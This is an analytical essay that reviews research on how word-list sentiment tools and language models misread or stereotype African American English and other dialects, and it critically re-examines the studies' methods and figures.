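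Just 500 of the study's texts were tweets, in which people chose their own spellings. The rest were speech written down by software or transcribers. Nobody labelled the texts for sentiment, so a difference in scores is not necessarily an error. If the AAE tweets really were more negative, an accurate tool would give them lower scores.

The measure of dialect is weak too. It counted 480 "AAE expressions" per interview with white speakers and 434 per interview with African American speakers. On YouTube, the reviewers whom the researchers took to be African American used 43% more of these expressions per video, but their videos were longer, and both groups averaged 1.03 per sentence. Many AAE expressions, such as "bad", are spelled the same as ordinary English words, and a search for strings of letters can't distinguish the two meanings. The count separated the groups clearly only on Twitter,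 where AAE tweets averaged 1.49 expressions and the others 1.04, so the YouTube and interview results are weak evidence about dialect.

### How a neutral score can hide a loss

Resende and colleagues conclude that word-list tools tend to be less biased than trained ones. But a tool that recognises nothing in a post gives it a neutral score, which can make the tool look unbiased. VADER's negative score, the share of a text it counts as negative, was zero for all six of the study's example sentences. The score is zero both for a happy sentence and for one in which VADER finds nothing to score, so it cannot by itself show that the tool has missed praise.

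Averages can hide the same loss. Suppose 100 people post about a bus service, 60 of them unhappy and 40 happy, and a tool scores each post at −0.5 or +0.5. If they all write in SAE, the average is −0.10. If they all write in AAE and the tool recognises nothing in half of each group's posts, it scores those posts 0 and the average is −0.05. The average is only slightly more favourable, but the tool has recorded 50 people as neutral. If the analyst reports only the balance of positive and negative posts, those 50 people are left out of the result, as they would be if a language filter had rejected their posts.

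Word lists do seem to mislabel text as neutral when they lack its vocabulary. When Hutto and Gilbert tested older lists on tweets, several wrongly labelled many tweets neutral, presumably because the lists lacked slang, emoticons and abbreviations. It is less clear whether this happens more often with AAE. Groenwold and colleagues also scored their paired endings with VADER and TextBlob and averaged the two scores. By this measure, 55.2% of the AAE endings and 55.1% of the SAE endings were neutral, and the negative shares were also within a percentage point of each other. The average score was slightly lower for AAE (0.03) than for SAE (0.08). However, a five-word ending contains few words that a list can score in either dialect, and the two endings in a pair can get different labels even when the totals match.

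Small shifts in score can also change a label. VADER's usual cut-offs are ±0.05 on its final score, and a total of 0.19 before conversion is enough to reach them, so one mildly scored word can decide the label. Resende and colleagues suggest that a cut-off of ±0.5 would largely remove the word-list tools' bias, but they do not report how many labels would change at VADER's usual cut-offs.

### An unfinished dictionary and tools still in circulation

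One remedy is to add the missing words to the list. vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions* advises having ten independent people rate each new word. Baxter and Van Doren, two doctoral students, proposed building an open-source sentiment dictionary of AAE in a similar way, using crowd ratings of vocabulary from AAE tweets, but they do not appear to have released it. Such a dictionary would help with missing words and opposite meanings, but VADER would still reverse the sentiment score twice for "ain't never" unless someone also changed its rules.

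Word lists have stayed in demand because people find them easy to interpret and use, according to Alshaabi, Van Oort and colleagues (2021) in *Augmenting semantic lexicons using word embeddings and transfer learning*. VADER was still being distributed in 2025 and 2026. NLTK's copy carries a 2025 copyright date, and an R version maintained by Roehrick, *Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner (VADER)*, has a build from May 2026. A JavaScript version, *vader-sentiment*, had about 1,100 weekly downloads in an undated count. These records don't show which companies or governments rely on the tool.

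Some users of VADER leave out part of its method. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, announced in *VADER Sentiment Lexicon Now Available in GCAM* that it was using VADER's word scores without the rules for negation and emphasis. This approach scores both "has never been good" and "ain't never been good" as positive, so it misreads the complaint in either dialect.

Roy and Javed (2025), in *NLP Bias and African American English*, set out to compare VADER and the trained language model RoBERTa with two newer large language models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, on AAE and SAE tweets. Their abstract describes the plan but gives no results. They chose tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had sorted by neighbourhood and vocabulary in 2016. That collection has no sentiment labels, so any measure of accuracy would depend on who added them.

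## How language models read the same message in different dialects

Large language models learn from web text that includes some AAE, and they interpret each word in context. In principle, they can learn that "neva" means "never" and that "ain't never" expresses a single negation, both of which VADER gets wrong. Researchers test whether a model reads dialect as accurately as the standard variety by giving it the same message in both.

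### The paired-text test and its assumption

Researchers rewrite a dialect post in the standard variety, or a standard post in dialect. They give a model both versions with identical instructions and compare the labels. Both versions have the same topic and occasion, so if the African American English texts score lower, it can't be because their writers were describing worse experiences.

The comparison works only if the two versions mean the same thing, and for sentiment that includes tone and strength of feeling. A rewriter who missed the habitual "be" in "The 40 bus be late", which means that the bus is regularly late, would produce "The 40 bus is late", which describes one occasion. A model that labelled the original negative and the rewrite neutral could be right both times, but the test would still count the different labels as a difference between dialects.

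Rewording a post can also change its label even when the meaning stays the same. If a post is borderline, such as one that mixes thanks with a complaint, a small change of wording may change its label in any dialect. Researchers can measure this by rewording SAE posts in SAE and counting how many labels change. Without that baseline, they can't tell how many of the changes in a paired test come from dialect.

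### Five thousand tweets and four models

Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025), in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a paired test on 5,000 AAE tweets of more than ten words from a collection that Blodgett released. They removed all non-ASCII characters, which would include emojis. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote each tweet in SAE. Four models from 2024 labelled both versions as positive, negative or neutral: GPT-4o-mini itself, Claude 3 Haiku, Phi-3-medium and Llama 3.1 8B.

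Their measure of agreement, which they call Dialectic Group Invariance, is the share of pairs in which both versions get the same label:

agreement = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*f*(AAE<sub>*i*</sub>) = *f*(SAE<sub>*i*</sub>)]

Here *N* is the number of pairs and *f* is the model's label for a text. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini turn the SAE versions back into AAE and calculated how often all three versions got the same label.

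| Model | Agreement, AAE and SAE | Labels that changed | Agreement, all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 21% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 21% | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.78 | 22% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.72 | 28% | 0.67 |

These scores don't show which version of a tweet the models rated more favourably. Llama's figures are the most useful for that. Llama labelled 3,101 of the AAE tweets negative. It labelled 2,500 of their SAE versions negative, 298 neutral and 303 positive, so about one in ten went from negative to positive. Only 94 tweets went from neutral in AAE to negative in SAE. An agreement of 0.79 means about 1,050 labels changed in all, so at least 57% of the changes made the SAE version look more favourable. The negative share was 62% for AAE and, by the same arithmetic, between 52% and 59% for SAE. The gap is therefore between three and ten points,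 a range that includes the eight-point gap Groenwold and colleagues found with DistilBERT.

The figures for the tweets turned back into AAE deserve less weight because they are inconsistent. Hassan and colleagues report that 978 tweets stayed positive for Llama and 491 went from positive to negative, a total of 1,469, but Llama had labelled only 1,160 of the original tweets positive.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

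Nobody labelled the 5,000 tweets by hand, so when a model gives the two versions of a tweet different labels, either the AAE or the SAE label may be wrong. Matching labels may both be wrong, and a model that called every text negative would still score a perfect 1.0.

Agreement also depends on how often a model uses each label. Llama gave 62% of the AAE tweets a single label, so many of its pairs would match by chance. If each model had labelled the SAE versions at random, in the same proportions as the AAE ones, Llama would have scored about 0.46 and Claude 3 Haiku a little under 0.4. This difference may explain some of Claude's lower score.

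Hassan and colleagues conclude that Claude 3 Haiku has the least bias and Llama the most, although by their measure Claude has the lowest agreement and Llama is tied for the highest. They rely partly on how many AAE tweets each model labelled negative: 3,101 for Llama, 2,222 for Claude and 2,099 for Phi-3. But Llama also labelled at least 2,594 of the SAE versions negative, more than either other model did for the AAE originals. Llama seems to give more negative labels in both dialects, which is different from treating them unequally.

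Rewriting a message in SAE can also change its tone. GPT-4o-mini turned "dont be such a bitch about thing" into the milder "don't be so difficult about things", and "wake dat ass up" into "wakes up". *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats "ass" in phrases like this as part of AAE grammar, where it stands for the person. Leaving it out of the SAE version is therefore reasonable, but the result may still sound calmer than the original. If a model labels the original negative and the milder version neutral, both labels may be correct.

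Other pairs are closer in meaning. In one tweet, the writer thanks the Lord for another morning and asks for strength "cuz these ppl irking my nerves", which the SAE version renders as "because these people are getting on my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku labelled the AAE version negative and the SAE version positive. Dialect and spelling are the most likely causes, but the tweet expresses both gratitude and annoyance, so either label is defensible. The study is good evidence that these models' labels are unstable when the dialect changes, and that the changes in Llama's labels tend to favour SAE. It can't show how many AAE tweets the models misread.

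### AAE versions of a test with known answers

Ziems and colleagues avoided both problems by starting from texts that already had correct labels and changing the dialect. They took GLUE, a standard set of language understanding tests, and wrote rules for eleven features of AAE grammar, such as dropping "is" and adding a second negative. They also replaced words using a list of 1,988 pairs learned mainly from the 2016 tweets. GLUE's sentiment test consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

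The researchers had tried a neural network that rewrites text in another style, but it invented some details and deleted others. Rules are more predictable, though they can change text they shouldn't. For example, the rule that drops the possessive "'s" should not alter the brand name Reese's Pieces. African American English speakers in Atlanta checked 2,556 of the rewritten sentences, with three people checking each one. Depending on the type of grammar, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, and all three accepted 58% to 85%. The speakers also disliked some spellings that the researchers took from the linguistics literature, such as "dey" for "there are".

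The researchers then tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on the original SAE reviews. Its sentiment accuracy was 94.6% on SAE, 93.2% with AAE grammar only, and 92.4% with AAE grammar and vocabulary. The drop from 94.6% to 92.4% is small, but it means roughly 40% more errors (7.6 per hundred reviews instead of 5.4). Accuracy was 92.0% on a separate set of 592 reviews that AAE speakers had approved or rewritten themselves.

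Double negatives also caused errors in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a second negative turned 6.9% of RoBERTa's correct answers into wrong ones, while using verbs without their usual endings did so for 2.9%.

The rules insert more dialect features than most people would use, which could exaggerate the loss. But the reviews keep the topics and arguments of the original SAE texts and have few of the abbreviations and local references found in real posts. A two-point drop on these texts is therefore weak evidence of how large the drop would be on tweets.

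### Real reviews and comments in three national varieties

*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used real Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain. Each country has its own standard English, so the study tests national varieties more than non-standard dialects. A native speaker of each variety labelled the texts for sentiment and sarcasm, and the team trained nine language models on them. An earlier study by the same group, *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (Srirag, Painter and colleagues, 2024), used star ratings as labels and included reviews from New York. The table gives average F-scores out of 100.

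| Test | American | Australian | British | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 1- and 5-star reviews (2024) | 93.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.0 |
| Sentiment, 2- and 4-star reviews (2024) | 86.5 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 75.6 |
| Sentiment, 2- and 4-star reviews (BESSTIE) | not tested | 94 | 86 | 64 |
| Sentiment, Reddit comments (BESSTIE) | not tested | 78 | 78 | 69 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments (BESSTIE) | not tested | 62 | 58 | 56 |

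Models read Indian English as well as American English when reviews expressed strong opinions. They did worse on Indian English in 2- and 4-star reviews, where people mix praise and complaint. A benchmark made only of strongly positive and negative reviews could therefore miss this difference.

Language may not explain the whole gap. In the 2024 data, only 15% of the Indian 2- and 4-star reviews had two stars, compared with 32% of the American ones. The models therefore had proportionally fewer negative Indian reviews to learn from, which lowers this kind of F-score in any variety. But in BESSTIE, about three-quarters of the reviews from every country were positive, and the Indian score was still the lowest by far.

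The average also hides large differences between models. Across the three varieties, Qwen2.5-72B averaged only 45 on the reviews, while Mistral-Small averaged 91, so Mistral-Small must have scored above 70 on the Indian reviews. A company that used Mistral-Small would see a much smaller gap than the one in the table.

Among the texts that Mistral got wrong, the researchers counted 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts, 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British texts. They took this as a sign that the model has difficulty with dialect. However, they did not report a count for the texts that Mistral got right, and Indian texts in general may contain many such features. Local slang was about as common in the misread Australian texts as in the Indian ones.

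BESSTIE may also leave out some of the most dialectal reviews, because it excludes any that a fastText program rated less than 98% likely to be English.

### Sarcasm

Suppose the 40 bus is late every night and a resident writes, "Love how the 40 be right on time." Read literally, this is praise. To recognise the complaint, a reader has to know that the bus is always late, or at least that people in the area say it is. Recognising sarcasm therefore takes local knowledge as well as familiarity with the vocabulary and grammar, and a model trained mostly on text from elsewhere may lack both.

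Models scored lowest on sarcasm in all three BESSTIE varieties, but the gap between Indian English and the others was only 2 to 6 points, narrower than for sentiment. These figures therefore don't show that models are less fair about sarcasm than about sentiment. People also found sarcasm harder. When a second native speaker labelled 50 texts from each variety, agreement was 0.47 to 0.63 for sarcasm and 0.61 to 0.79 for sentiment, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

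Dialect matters more when a model trained on one variety is applied to another. Training Mistral to detect sentiment in one variety left its performance on the others about the same. Training it to detect sarcasm in one variety improved its performance on that variety but worsened it on the others. A sarcasm detector trained on British comments may therefore not work on Indian ones.

Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, ran a paired test with known answers, although it concerns mixed Hindi and English rather than a dialect. They used headlines from the satirical site The Onion, which counted as sarcastic, and from HuffPost, which counted as sincere. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the headlines in mixed Hindi and English. Four models then judged whether 2,344 of them were sarcastic. Half were, so guessing would score 50%.

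| Model | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in Hindi-English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 69.5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.8 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Mistral | 60.8 | 53.4 |

Llama's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The prompt probably caused some of that drop, because accuracy on the mixed text rose to 62.3% when the prompt included examples. Bilingual checkers also found 15% of a sample of Gemini's rewrites unsatisfactory, so Gemini may have spoiled some of the jokes before they were given to the other models.

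### Vietnamese dialects

Standard written Vietnamese is based on the northern dialect, and central dialects differ from it most. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) asked people from six regions to rewrite 400 standard texts in their own dialect, while the correct answers stayed the same. They tested ten models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on four tasks, one of which was to name the emotion in a social media post.

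| Version of the post | Emotion accuracy, average of ten models (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.4 | 60 |
| Northern | 42.1 | 56 |
| Thanh Hoa (north-central) | 41.6 | 61 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh (north-central) | 35.5 | 56 |
| Quang Binh to Hue (north-central) | 35.0 | 60 |
| South-central | 41.0 | 62 |
| Southern | 40.7 | 56 |

The models' accuracy fell by about six points on each of two central dialects and by almost nothing on the other four. An average over all dialects would have hidden this difference. The northern rewrites also serve as a rough baseline for the effect of rewording, since they changed the text but did not lower average accuracy.

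GPT-4o scored highest, and its scores show no clear pattern by region. Each score seems to be based on about 100 posts, so a difference of a few points reflects only a few posts. The smaller models' scores could drop sharply. Qwen2.5-3B scored 51% on the standard posts but 34% on posts from the region stretching from Quang Binh to Hue.

Native speakers or long-term residents wrote the rewrites, but reviewers judged that 72.1% fully kept the meaning, 21.4% partly kept it and 6.5% did not. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be correct readings of a message whose meaning had changed. The team also chose texts with many words that vary by region, so a random sample of posts would probably show a smaller loss of accuracy.

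### Arabic dialects and newer models

Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school but usually speak, and often post, in a regional dialect. Recent tests compare how well language models handle the two in reading, reasoning and moderation. They don't measure sentiment, but they include newer models than the AAE studies do.

*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested many models on the same exam questions in Standard Arabic and several dialects, and average accuracy was lower in every dialect. The size of the loss depends on the task. In *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026), the model Jev 1.14.0 lost 2.8 points on reading comprehension in Egyptian Arabic and 8.6 points in Mesopotamian Arabic. On SIB-200, where the task is only to identify a sentence's topic, it lost 0.4 points across all dialects, too little to distinguish from zero. A few familiar words are often enough to identify a topic,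 while the answer to a reading question can depend on one negation or pronoun. The loss on sentiment classification probably falls between the two.

A model can have a small gap between the standard language and a dialect and still perform poorly in both. On questions about banking, the Arabic model Jais scored 20.4% in standard Arabic and 16.6% in dialect.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest in any of these studies, on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. It sorted each region's comments by how far they were from standard Arabic. From the least dialectal quarter of comments to the most dialectal, the error rate rose by 19.1 percentage points for Fanar and 12.5 for ALLaM, both Arabic models. It rose by 0.7 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, which could be due to chance.

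GPT-4o's results in Vietnamese also suggest that the strongest general models perform almost as well when the dialect changes, which is a reason to doubt that Hassan and colleagues' 2024 figures describe current models. But there appears to be no published paired test of AAE sentiment on the leading models of late 2026, and many companies label millions of posts with small, cheap models.

### Rewriting posts in the standard variety

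An analyst could translate dialect posts into the standard variety before scoring them, if the model reads that variety better. Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026), in *ViDia2Std*, collected 13,657 Vietnamese sentences based on Facebook comments and had native speakers write a standard version of each. They used these pairs to train models that rewrite dialect in standard Vietnamese. On 1,603 test sentences, rewriting raised the accuracy of an existing Vietnamese sentiment model from 50.6% to 62.1%. It corrected 265 of the sentiment model's labels and made 80 correct ones wrong.

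Before rewriting, the sentiment model found only 45% of the negative comments, and only 32% of the comments it called positive were actually positive. After rewriting, these figures were 62% and 44%. The model had therefore been missing complaints and reporting too much praise, whereas Llama tended to make AAE speakers look more negative.

Ta and colleagues measured accuracy against answers from two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. The two models agreed fairly well with each other, but they may share mistakes about dialect. The gain of 11.5 points is an increase in agreement with those models, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with speakers of the dialects would be.

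Rewriting can also remove the feeling that the analyst wants to measure. For positive comments, rewriting corrected 12 wrong labels and made 28 correct ones wrong. Ta and colleagues warn that their models sometimes "over-normalize" comments and remove cues of tone and style. Of the 252 English translations they examined that got worse after rewriting, they traced 44 to a rewrite that had changed the meaning. Before rewriting, they had already removed emojis and repeated letters, which often show how strongly someone feels.

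Rewriting "such a bitch" as "so difficult" in an AAE post could make an angry post seem mild. A rewriter that missed a habitual "be" could turn a complaint that the service is regularly late into a report of one delay. Even if the sentiment model scored the rewritten text correctly, the score would not reflect the original post, and an analyst who kept only the rewritten text could not detect the error. It is safer to keep both versions and have a speaker of the dialect check the posts whose sentiment labels differ between them.

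### Training on dialect

Training a model on dialect leaves the post as it is. When Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on both the SAE reviews and their AAE versions, its accuracy on the reviews that AAE speakers had checked rose from 92.0% to 93.2%, which recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost on AAE. Its accuracy on SAE did not fall (94.6% before, 94.8% after).

Results are less consistent for a larger model. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued training three models on the International Corpus of English, about 20 million words and word pieces of speech and writing in 18 national varieties. They then retrained the models to follow instructions and tested them on BESSTIE.

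| Model and task | Original | After the dialect texts | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, sarcasm | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sarcasm | 38.3 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sarcasm | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 |

Only Qwen clearly improved. Llama ended slightly worse on sentiment and unchanged on sarcasm, and Gemma ended worse on both. Further training that rewarded dialect features made little consistent difference to these scores. Training Qwen for one variety at a time also made little consistent difference, giving sentiment scores of 88 to 90.

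Qwen's average on the AAE tests in VALUE also rose from 56.1 to 65.6, but its average on the original SAE tests fell from 68.4 to 64.0. The gap therefore narrowed partly because Qwen did worse in SAE. Gemma lost about nine points on the AAE tests and twelve on the SAE tests.

The choice of training text may explain why the gains were so uneven. The International Corpus of English consists mainly of formal and semi-formal material such as legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts, and Painter and colleagues warn that their models may not carry over to social media. Majumder and Sen had more success with a narrower approach. They trained the much smaller DistilBERT on English headlines and then on 2,342 headlines in mixed Hindi and English. It reached 84% on the mixed test, more than 20 points above any of the four large models. But all its training headlines came from the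 same two sites as the test headlines, so it may have learned to recognise The Onion's style, which would not help it detect sarcasm in a resident's post about a bus.

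## Guessing a writer's opinion from dialect

A model can interpret every word of a post correctly and still get the writer's opinion wrong, because it may use the dialect to guess who is writing and what that person probably thinks. Suppose a resident posts, "They really voting on the bus tax tonight." The post gives no opinion, but a model instructed to answer "for" or "against" has to pick one. The missing "are" suggests AAE. If the model has learned that people who write in AAE usually support such taxes, it will tend to answer "for".

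Guessing a writer's opinion from dialect produces different errors from failing to understand the dialect. A model that can't interpret AAE will miss supporters and opponents of the tax alike, while one that treats AAE as a sign of support will find nearly all the supporters but mislabel many of the opponents.

### When dialect and opinion are correlated

How people write sometimes correlates with what they think. Shoemark and colleagues (2017) studied Scots words on Twitter around Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. Stewart, Pinter and Eisenstein (2018), in *Sí o no, ¿què penses?*, repeated the study for Catalonia's 2017 referendum and compared the results. Both teams inferred people's positions from the hashtags they used.

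In Scotland, supporters of independence used Scots at about twice the rate of opponents, but both rates were tiny (1.44% and 0.73%). About 45% of voters chose independence in the referendum. If Twitter users had split the same way, a single Scots word would raise the probability that its writer supported independence from 45% to about 62%. A program that labelled every such writer a supporter would be wrong nearly four times in ten. People also used slightly less Scots in tweets about the referendum than in other tweets, so the clue was rarer in the tweets an analyst would collect.

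The correlation was stronger in Catalonia, where people chose between two languages. Counting only tweets in Catalan or Spanish, supporters of independence wrote an average of 27.7% of their tweets in Catalan, and opponents 5.9%. Given equal numbers of tweets from each side, a program that classified Catalan tweets as support and Spanish tweets as opposition would be right 61% of the time and would misclassify 72% of supporters' tweets. People in Catalonia used more Catalan in referendum tweets than in their other tweets, though not significantly more than in other tweets with hashtags. The Scots showed no such increase, so a rule learned from one referendum could fail in another.

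Even a much stronger correlation would be a poor basis for measuring opinion. Suppose 80% of a city's AAE writers supported past bus taxes, and a model now has to label 100 AAE posts whose position is unclear. If support has not changed and the model answers "for" every time, it gets 80 right, compared with about 50 by tossing a coin. Developers who choose models by their accuracy would count that as an improvement, but the model has mislabeled all 20 opponents as supporters. If support later fell to 60%, the model would still label all 100 posts "for", because its labels would reflect the group's past support rather than its current opinion.

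### Traits that models attach to dialect

A model that uses dialect as a clue to opinion must first associate the dialect with a kind of person. Most research on such associations concerns character and adapts the matched-guise technique from the 1960s, in which listeners rate the speakers of recordings that differ only in accent or language. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in AAE and SAE and asked them to describe the person who would say each one. The models linked AAE with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", but showed little bias when asked about African Americans explicitly. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

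Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, ran a similar test on seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 Wikipedia articles written in these dialects, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and had a native speaker correct the translations. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, then read a passage by "Writer A" and its counterpart by "Writer B" and assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to one writer or the other. The bias score is

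bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern, and a score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated". In a second task, the models recommended jobs, houses or workshops for the two writers. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education in this task, meaning that more than 95% of its decisions gave the dialect writer the option associated with less schooling.

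These scores exaggerate the strength of the associations. The models had to choose between two writers, so a slight leaning repeated every time produces a score near 1. But odd spelling alone does not explain the bias. When Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passage with a standard passage full of random errors, the bias was weaker for every trait except friendliness.

Larger models were also more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the recommendation task with dialect passages, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models' better understanding of language and the world may strengthen such associations. If so, as models improve, they could misunderstand text less often but make more guesses about the writer.

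Comparing two dialects directly can increase a language model's bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, 2026) reused the 2,019 AAE tweets and SAE translations that Groenwold and colleagues had collected. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model) rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated the AAE versions more negatively when they read each tweet alone, and the gap grew when they read both versions together. Other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. Milder wording in the SAE translations may explain some of the gap in rudeness, but it is less likely to explain the gap in intelligence.

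Most opinion tools label posts one at a time, as in the milder condition. A tool that puts a batch of posts into one prompt would let the model compare them, but this study did not test this.

Both studies give analysts reason to be cautious about telling a model that a post is in AAE as a way to help it. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect widened the gap in trait ratings, and Bui and colleagues found that it usually produced more bias than showing a passage written in the dialect. Neither study tested whether such a label affects how models read opinions.

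Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets alone, but the improvement was inconsistent when it was given both versions together. Instructions to avoid bias often helped too, but their effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

Two reports from late 2026 describe a newer study, Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. One is Smith's interview with the two researchers, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), and the other is an article from their university, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026). Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each with the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin.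 They then measured how strongly ten open-weight models associated the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words like "reliable" or "shady".

Including the Nigerian varieties addresses a weakness of earlier work. AAE differs from SAE in both its association with Black speakers and its social prestige, so comparing only those two can't separate the effect of race from that of prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin are both associated with Black speakers but differ in prestige. The researchers found that models attached different stereotypes to different varieties, according to Dalhousie News.

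Abdullah told Smith that this bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words and may not appear in the text it produces. This limits its effect on opinion measurement. If the dialect lowers a model's probability of "for" from 90% to 85%, the model will normally still answer "for", and the tool will record the same label. The same shift could change a post's label if the probability was already close to 50%.

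### Character is not opinion

None of these studies measured whether a model misread an opinion. A model could rate the writer of the bus post as uneducated and still correctly label the post as support for the tax. A model with no negative associations could still predict that AAE writers vote a certain way.

Character judgements do direct harm when the user wants to assess character. *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, from UChicago News, gives the example of an employer that uses AI to scan applicants' social media. A city that counts support for a bus tax doesn't ask the model to judge character. For that use, these studies show only that models recognise dialects and connect them with social groups, which is a necessary step towards guessing an opinion. A test of stance detection is needed to show whether models go on to guess opinions from dialect.

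### Trump, Biden and Sanders

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, ran such a test on 20,914 posts from Twitter (now X) about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, already labelled as for or against the politician. The vocabulary model from 2016 classed 339 of them, or 1.6%, as AAE. The researchers compared these with SAE samples of the same size, with the same share of posts supporting the politician. The AAE and SAE posts could make quite different points, because they were not paired texts.

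Five models labelled the posts: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. The prompt contained the politician's name and an instruction to answer only "FAVOR" or "AGAINST". It included no examples, which is what "zero-shot" means in the title.

To measure bias, the researchers used the equal opportunity difference:

EO = P(model says "favour" | post is in favour, AAE) − P(model says "favour" | post is in favour, SAE)

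The measure is the model's sensitivity to support in AAE minus its sensitivity to support in SAE. If a model detects 72% of the supportive AAE posts and 80% of the supportive SAE posts, the difference is −0.08. A value of 0 means the model detects support equally well in both dialects. The researchers calculated the same difference for posts opposing each politician.

Using the two versions together can show whether a model misunderstands AAE or infers the writer's opinion from the dialect. If the model has trouble processing AAE, both differences should be negative, because it misses both support and opposition. If it associates AAE with opposition to Trump, the difference should be positive for posts against him and negative for posts in his favour.

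The abstract reports "significant stereotypes", including an association between AAE and opposition to Trump. The results section, however, reports "very little bias" related to AAE and describes only two differences, both small and both in FLAN-T5-large. That model seemed to label AAE posts as against Trump more readily than SAE posts, and SAE posts as against Biden more readily than AAE posts. These errors would be expected if the model treated AAE as a sign that the writer was a Democrat. But FLAN-T5-large has fewer than a billion parameters and is by far the smallest of the four open models, so the abstract's claim about language models in general has very little support.

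### How much of the difference is chance

Dubreuil and colleagues also averaged the differences for each model, ignoring plus and minus signs. The averages ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. This average can't be negative, so random variation alone would push it above zero even if a model performed equally well on both dialects.

A rough calculation gives the amount to expect. If the 339 AAE posts divide evenly among the three politicians, there are 113 for each, of which about 55 are supportive. If the model's true sensitivity is 80% in both dialects, the sensitivity measured on *n* = 55 posts will differ from the true value by an average of about

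0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 55) = 0.04

The 0.8 in front converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference. The calculation leaves out random variation on the SAE side because the researchers averaged their results over 1,000 samples drawn from more than 20,000 SAE posts, which removes most of that variation. They reused the same few AAE posts repeatedly. If the SAE side had been a single sample of 55 posts, the expected difference would be about 0.06.

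The last column of the table shows the result of adapting this calculation to each model, with the model's F-score in place of its sensitivity. It leaves out posts for which the model gave neither of the two permitted answers.

| Model | F-score | Posts without a valid answer (%) | Average absolute difference | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
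| FLAN-T5-large | 0.69 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.48 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

GPT-3.5 shows no more difference between dialects than chance would produce. The same may be true of Llama, but its figure is hard to interpret because it gave no valid answer for most posts. If the missing answers counted as errors, the chance figure would be about 0.05. Falcon's small difference is not evidence of fairness, because a model that guesses would also treat both dialects alike. With two roughly balanced answers, guessing would give an F-score of about 0.5.

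Mistral and FLAN-T5-large exceed the chance figure by 0.03 or 0.04. Each average combines six differences (three politicians, for and against), and chance would typically move such an average by only about 0.015. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain all of the excess, though an uneven split of AAE posts among the politicians would raise the chance figure a little. The rest may not be due to dialect, because the AAE posts may have been shorter or less clear in stance. The average also ignores the direction of each difference, so it can't be used to tell whether Mistral leaned towards one stance in AAE or just made more errors.

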